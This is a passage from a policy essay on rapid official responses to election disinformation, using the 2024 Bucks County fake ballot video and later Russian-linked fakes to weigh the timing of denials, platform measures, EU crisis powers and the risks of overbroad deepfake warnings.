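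People tend to believe a speaker who has something to lose by making the statement. In the 2022 experiment, testimony from Republicans raised other Republicans' acceptance of Biden's victory by 11 points, compared with 6 points for prebunking. In September, an election office can ask each party to name someone who will look at the evidence and speak at short notice. An emergency manager might arrange the same with a fire chief or a pastor in a district where people distrust the government. The election office also needs one person, and a deputy, with authority to release a statement without waiting for a meeting.

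How certain that person must be depends on two costs. Let *q* be the probability that a statement is correct, *M* the harm done by another hour of silence, and *C* the harm done by having to withdraw the statement. If an hour's checking would settle the question, publishing now is better when (1 − *q*) · *C* is less than *M*, or

*q* > 1 − *M*/*C*

If having to withdraw a statement would do 20 times as much harm as an hour of silence, the office should be at least 95% sure before it speaks. If a false evacuation notice is sending people towards a fire, an hour of silence may do as much harm as a withdrawal, and the office should speak as soon as it has good reason to think the notice is false.

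The rule works better for separate facts than for a whole story. An election office can be almost certain within an hour that an envelope in a video isn't one of its own, but it may need days to learn who made the video and may never learn why. A good first statement gives the facts that pass the test, lists the open questions and sets a time for the next update, even if there may be nothing new to report then.

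### The fake ballots in Bucks County

Bucks County, outside Philadelphia, was one of the most closely watched places in the 2024 presidential election. On 24 October, 12 days before the vote, a video appeared to show somebody there opening mail ballots, tearing up those for Trump and keeping those for Kamala Harris. Goldin, Catalini and Swenson (2024), in *Russian actors made fake video depicting mail-in ballots for Trump being destroyed*, give most of this sequence:

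- **Thursday afternoon.** A conservative account on X posts the video. Residents complain to the authorities, and the police chief of a small town in the county calls the district attorney, Jennifer Schorn. She comes out of a court conference, sees the calls about the video and starts an investigation.
- **Within three hours.** The county's election board and law enforcement declare the video a fake. The board's statement is bipartisan, and it reports the video to the FBI.
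- **Afterwards.** The user who made the video popular deletes the post and shares other people's posts calling it fake.
- **Friday night.** Three federal agencies blame Russia, about a day after the video appeared.

Officials could respond quickly because they could compare the video with real ballot materials. The envelopes in the video were the wrong shade of green, too glossy, and missing voters' return addresses. Pennsylvania law also forbids staff to open mail ballots before 7 a.m. on Election Day. Schorn did not want to disclose all the evidence behind her office's conclusion, because forgers could use it to make better fakes. That is a sensible reason to withhold some of the evidence, but an office that withholds all of it depends on public trust it may not have.

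The county's Republicans and Democrats both condemned the video. The Republican committee called it an attempt to scare voters away from mail ballots, which mattered because the video was aimed at Republicans. America PAC, the pro-Trump campaign group funded by X's owner, Elon Musk, denounced it too.

The federal statement addressed who was behind the video. ODNI (2024), the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, issued it with the FBI and CISA. The three agencies noted that local officials had already debunked the video's contents. They blamed Russian actors for having "manufactured and amplified" it as part of a wider effort to undermine trust in the election, and expected Russia to release more such material before and after the vote. The agencies said they had relied on available intelligence and earlier Russian operations, but The Washington Times (2024) pointed out that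 they did not say where the video had appeared or which Russians were responsible. Researchers had already linked it to Storm-1516, so the statement added official authority more than new evidence.

A week later, in another staged video, a man claiming to be a Haitian immigrant said he was voting repeatedly in Georgia. Georgia's Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, called it fake the same day, and the three agencies blamed Russia the next day. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network produces videos falsely depicting 2024 election fraud*, a registered Russian agent in Australia had paid an unwitting American influencer $100 to post one of the network's videos.

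### Did speed limit the spread?

Nobody can say how far the Bucks County video would have travelled without the denial. One post of it had more than 580,000 views before its owner deleted it, according to KENS 5 (2024). An account quoted in Check Your Fact's *Video Showing Bucks County Election Worker Ripping Up Ballots Is Fake* (2024) was still presenting it as real in a post dated 25 October. The Texas video about James Talarico in October 2026 offers a rough comparison, because the same Russian network was probably responsible:

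| | Bucks County, 2024 | Georgia, 2024 | Texas, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who denied it | County, within three hours | State, the same day | The candidate's campaign |
| Federal attribution | The next night | The next day | None found by the eve of the vote |
| Removal | A popular poster deleted it | First known poster deleted it; X acted against other posts | X suspended the first account by late the next day |
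| Recorded views | Over 580,000 for one post | Hundreds of thousands | About 857,000 for one video in 24 hours |

The Texas figure comes from NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). The counts cover different things, and an accusation against a candidate may spread differently from one about ballots. Three such cases cannot show that a faster denial means fewer views.

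The sooner a denial comes, the more people it can reach before the video does. If half of a video's remaining audience sees it every six hours, 71% of the audience has yet to see it after three hours, 25% after 12 hours and 6% after a day. The six-hour rate is invented, but at that rate the county's denial could have helped a great deal, while the federal statement came too late to do much about this video. The federal statement could still prepare people for the next fake, which arrived six days later.

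A quick denial also gives other people, and AI chatbots, something to cite. The Bucks County poster could share the county's statement, and reporters could call the video fake in their first headline. Google's and Microsoft's chatbots repeated the accusation against Talarico, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that this is most likely when no authoritative rebuttal exists. It wants AI companies to make chatbots indicate when little information is available. An office can help by publishing each denial as a dated web page that uses the words people are likely to search for.

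### Which claims to ignore

A denial can introduce a false claim to people who had never heard it. Experiments seldom find that a correction strengthens the belief it attacks, so the main risk is extra exposure. Let *h* be the share of a denial's audience who have already heard the claim, *c* the share of those people whom the denial corrects, and *p* the share of the others who start to believe the claim or wonder about it. The denial does more good than harm when

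*h* · *c* > (1 − *h*) · *p*

If *c* is 20% and *p* is 2%, the denial is worthwhile once about 9% of its audience have heard the claim. By that standard, Hawaii's officials were right to say nothing about the Chinese posts on a "weather weapon", most of which had almost no audience. An office can also raise that share by replying where the claim is spreading instead of calling a press conference.

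The Texas video shows why officials have to keep checking how far a false claim has spread. The account that first posted it was a month old and had few followers, and a network of 15 probable bots shared it at once. Three large accounts picked it up about 12 hours later. Before then, a public denial would probably have reached more people than the video had. That was a good time to report the video to X, warn a few journalists privately and write the denial, then publish it when the first large account posted.

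Wrong instructions are an exception. If ten people receive a text with a false polling address, the county can publish the right address immediately without repeating the false one, so *p* is close to zero.

### Rumour pages, regular updates and faster counts

An official rumour-control page collects false claims and the answers to them. CISA started one called Rumor vs. Reality before the 2020 US election, and FEMA ran one after Hurricane Helene. The 2022 experiment, which used CISA's material, comes closest to testing such a page, but the researchers showed people the text rather than leaving them to find it. Voters who distrust the government are unlikely to look for its rumour page. Such a page is probably most useful as a source of answers that journalists, local officials and search tools can pass on.

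Public information pages depend on the independence of whoever runs them. Two weeks after the 2020 election, Trump dismissed Christopher Krebs, the director of CISA, which had contradicted claims of fraud. A state that relied on a federal page would need its own copy of the information.

During a count, officials can promise updates at fixed hours and publish the number of uncounted ballots of each type, so that a change of leader does not surprise people. If they stream the count, a caption can explain what staff are doing with damaged ballots. Nobody seems to have compared belief in fraud in places that take these steps with belief in fraud elsewhere.

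Faster counting shortens the window, and it works even if people don't trust the election office. Suppose a county has 100,000 mail ballots and staff can process 5,000 an hour. If the law makes them wait until 7 a.m. on Election Day, they finish at 3 a.m. the next morning. If the law lets them do ten hours of the work on Monday, they finish at 5 p.m. on Election Day, before the polls close. Staff must keep the early totals secret, and ballots that arrive late will still take longer. The Pennsylvania rule did make the Bucks County video easier to disprove in 2024, because nobody could lawfully open a ballot in October.

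### What platforms can do in the first hours

Platforms can remove a post, label it or stop recommending it. After the Georgia video, Facebook added labels with the intelligence agencies' finding, so the federal statement helped even though it came a day late (Michigan Public's *Fake videos from Russian propagandists aim to raise tensions* (2024)). Copies can remain online after a platform removes a post. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reports that X took down the first posts of the videos against Talarico and Sherrod Brown, a Senate candidate in Ohio, but copies were still online on 27 October, some with hundreds of shares.

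X relies heavily on Community Notes, short corrections that users write. A note appears publicly only if enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This protects against one side voting down the other's posts, but it delays or blocks notes on the claims that divide people. In October 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about US elections for which users had written accurate notes. In 209 cases, or 74%, X did not show the note to everyone. These were selected posts, so the share may not hold for all false claims. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that over 90% of 1.76 million notes had never appeared, though many of those may have deserved rejection. Notes published in 2025 took an average of 14 days to appear.

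Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, compared posts that received a note with similar posts without one. Reposts fell by almost half once a note appeared, but by only about 11% over the life of the post, which implies that around three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note arrived. Notes are therefore useful against a rumour that lasts for weeks but weak against one released two days before a vote.

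### The EU's crisis powers and the risk of censorship

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, includes emergency powers for events that seriously threaten public security or public health. If a board of national regulators recommends it, the European Commission can require the largest platforms to assess how their services add to the threat and to respond proportionately. The requirement can last up to three months and be extended by up to three more. The platforms choose the specific measures, and the Commission must publish its decision.

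This procedure seems too slow for the first day of a crisis. The Act also provides for voluntary protocols that platforms and authorities agree on in advance, for example to display official information prominently, and these could start faster. Ordinary enforcement is slower than either. The Commission opened its case against TikTok over the Romanian election on 17 December 2024, 11 days after the court annulled the vote.

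Crisis powers can also suppress true reports. A government could call an embarrassing leak a threat to public security, and a platform that fears a fine may remove too much. Companies can wrongly block reports even without a government order. In October 2020, three weeks before the US election, Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* article about emails from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter because it suspected the emails had been hacked. Twitter reversed its policy within days, and other newspapers later authenticated some of the emails.

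The Digital Services Act's three-month limit and duty to publish are protections, but three months can be longer than an entire election campaign. A narrower rule would be safer. During a window, authorities could ask platforms for urgent action only on checkable claims about procedure, such as a false voting date, and would publish every request. They would answer other claims in public, as officials in Bucks County did when they disproved the video without ordering anyone to remove it.

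### What the United States lost before the 2026 midterms

Fear of censorship shaped American policy before the midterms. According to Lawfare, by 2024 federal agencies had resumed contact with platforms and were exposing foreign operations, but were still wary of addressing rumours that began at home. The second Trump administration pulled back much further. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026), the FBI closed its task force on foreign influence and ODNI scaled back its centre for tracking such influence. CISA lost about a third of its staff, reportedly including more than a dozen people who monitored foreign disinformation about elections. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, opposed the cuts.

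State officials of both parties described the effects of this in NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*. Raffensperger said Georgia received 30 federal threat briefings in 2020 and none in 2026. Minnesota hired private companies to run its security tests and exercises, but its secretary of state, Steve Simon, said a state could not "just go to a store and buy" intelligence briefings. The federal government used to fund a service that shares warnings between states, but Georgia, Minnesota, Washington and New Mexico had to pay for it themselves.

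Missouri's Republican secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, was not concerned about the loss of federal support. Simon himself thought states were far better prepared than in 2016. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees CISA, said the agency's earlier budget had concealed "censorship, branding, and electioneering" and that CISA still delivered timely intelligence.

States' trust in federal agencies had also broken down, and money alone would not repair it. Landers and Adams report in *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away* that one official on the August call asked why states should trust CISA when the homeland security secretary had threatened to prosecute election officials. Another compared the briefing to "security theater". Lyngaas and Perez report in *States’ mistrust of Trump’s fraud crusade could hinder fight against foreign influence*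 that federal officials worried states now suspected even a routine FBI email.

The response to the Texas video may have lacked a federal statement naming Russia. Researchers attributed the video to Storm-1516 within about a day, roughly as fast as the federal agencies had attributed the Bucks County video. But *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), published in a newsletter critical of the administration, found no such statement from ODNI, the FBI or CISA by the night before the vote. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans* (2026) reports that two Democrats in Congress, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, named Russia after a classified briefing.

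Both men had an obvious interest in defending a Democratic candidate. A statement from a Republican administration would have gone against its own party's interest, and that kind of testimony moved Republicans most in the 2022 experiment. Kim Wyman, a former CISA official, argues that early attribution "changes the way people are going to accept that information" (Livesay). That is plausible, but nobody measured how the 2024 statements affected belief, so the harm from their absence in 2026 is unknown.

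### When warnings make people doubt the truth

Constant warnings about fakes can lead people to reject genuine footage and results. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found in two experiments that warning people about deepfakes did not help them recognise manipulated videos, but did make them more likely to think real ones were fake. Real footage is far more common than fake footage, so even a small rise in doubt about it can do more harm than good. Suppose people see 1,000 clips during a crisis, 20 of them fake, and a warning raises the share of fakes they doubt from 30% to 50% and the share of real clips they doubt from 5% to 10%. They would then doubt four more fakes and 49 more real clips.

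Dishonest officials can exploit doubt about what is real by calling a true recording a deepfake. During the Iran war, some people rejected verified pictures of the dead. Institutions can make genuine evidence harder to dismiss by confirming real footage as promptly as they deny fakes, which also builds a record that people can check.

Specific warnings do less damage than general ones. "Be careful what you believe" applies as much to the official result as to a forged ballot video. A county could instead show what its envelopes look like, give the first day staff may open them, and provide a phone number for anyone who sees something different. In Bucks County, residents' complaints started the investigation.
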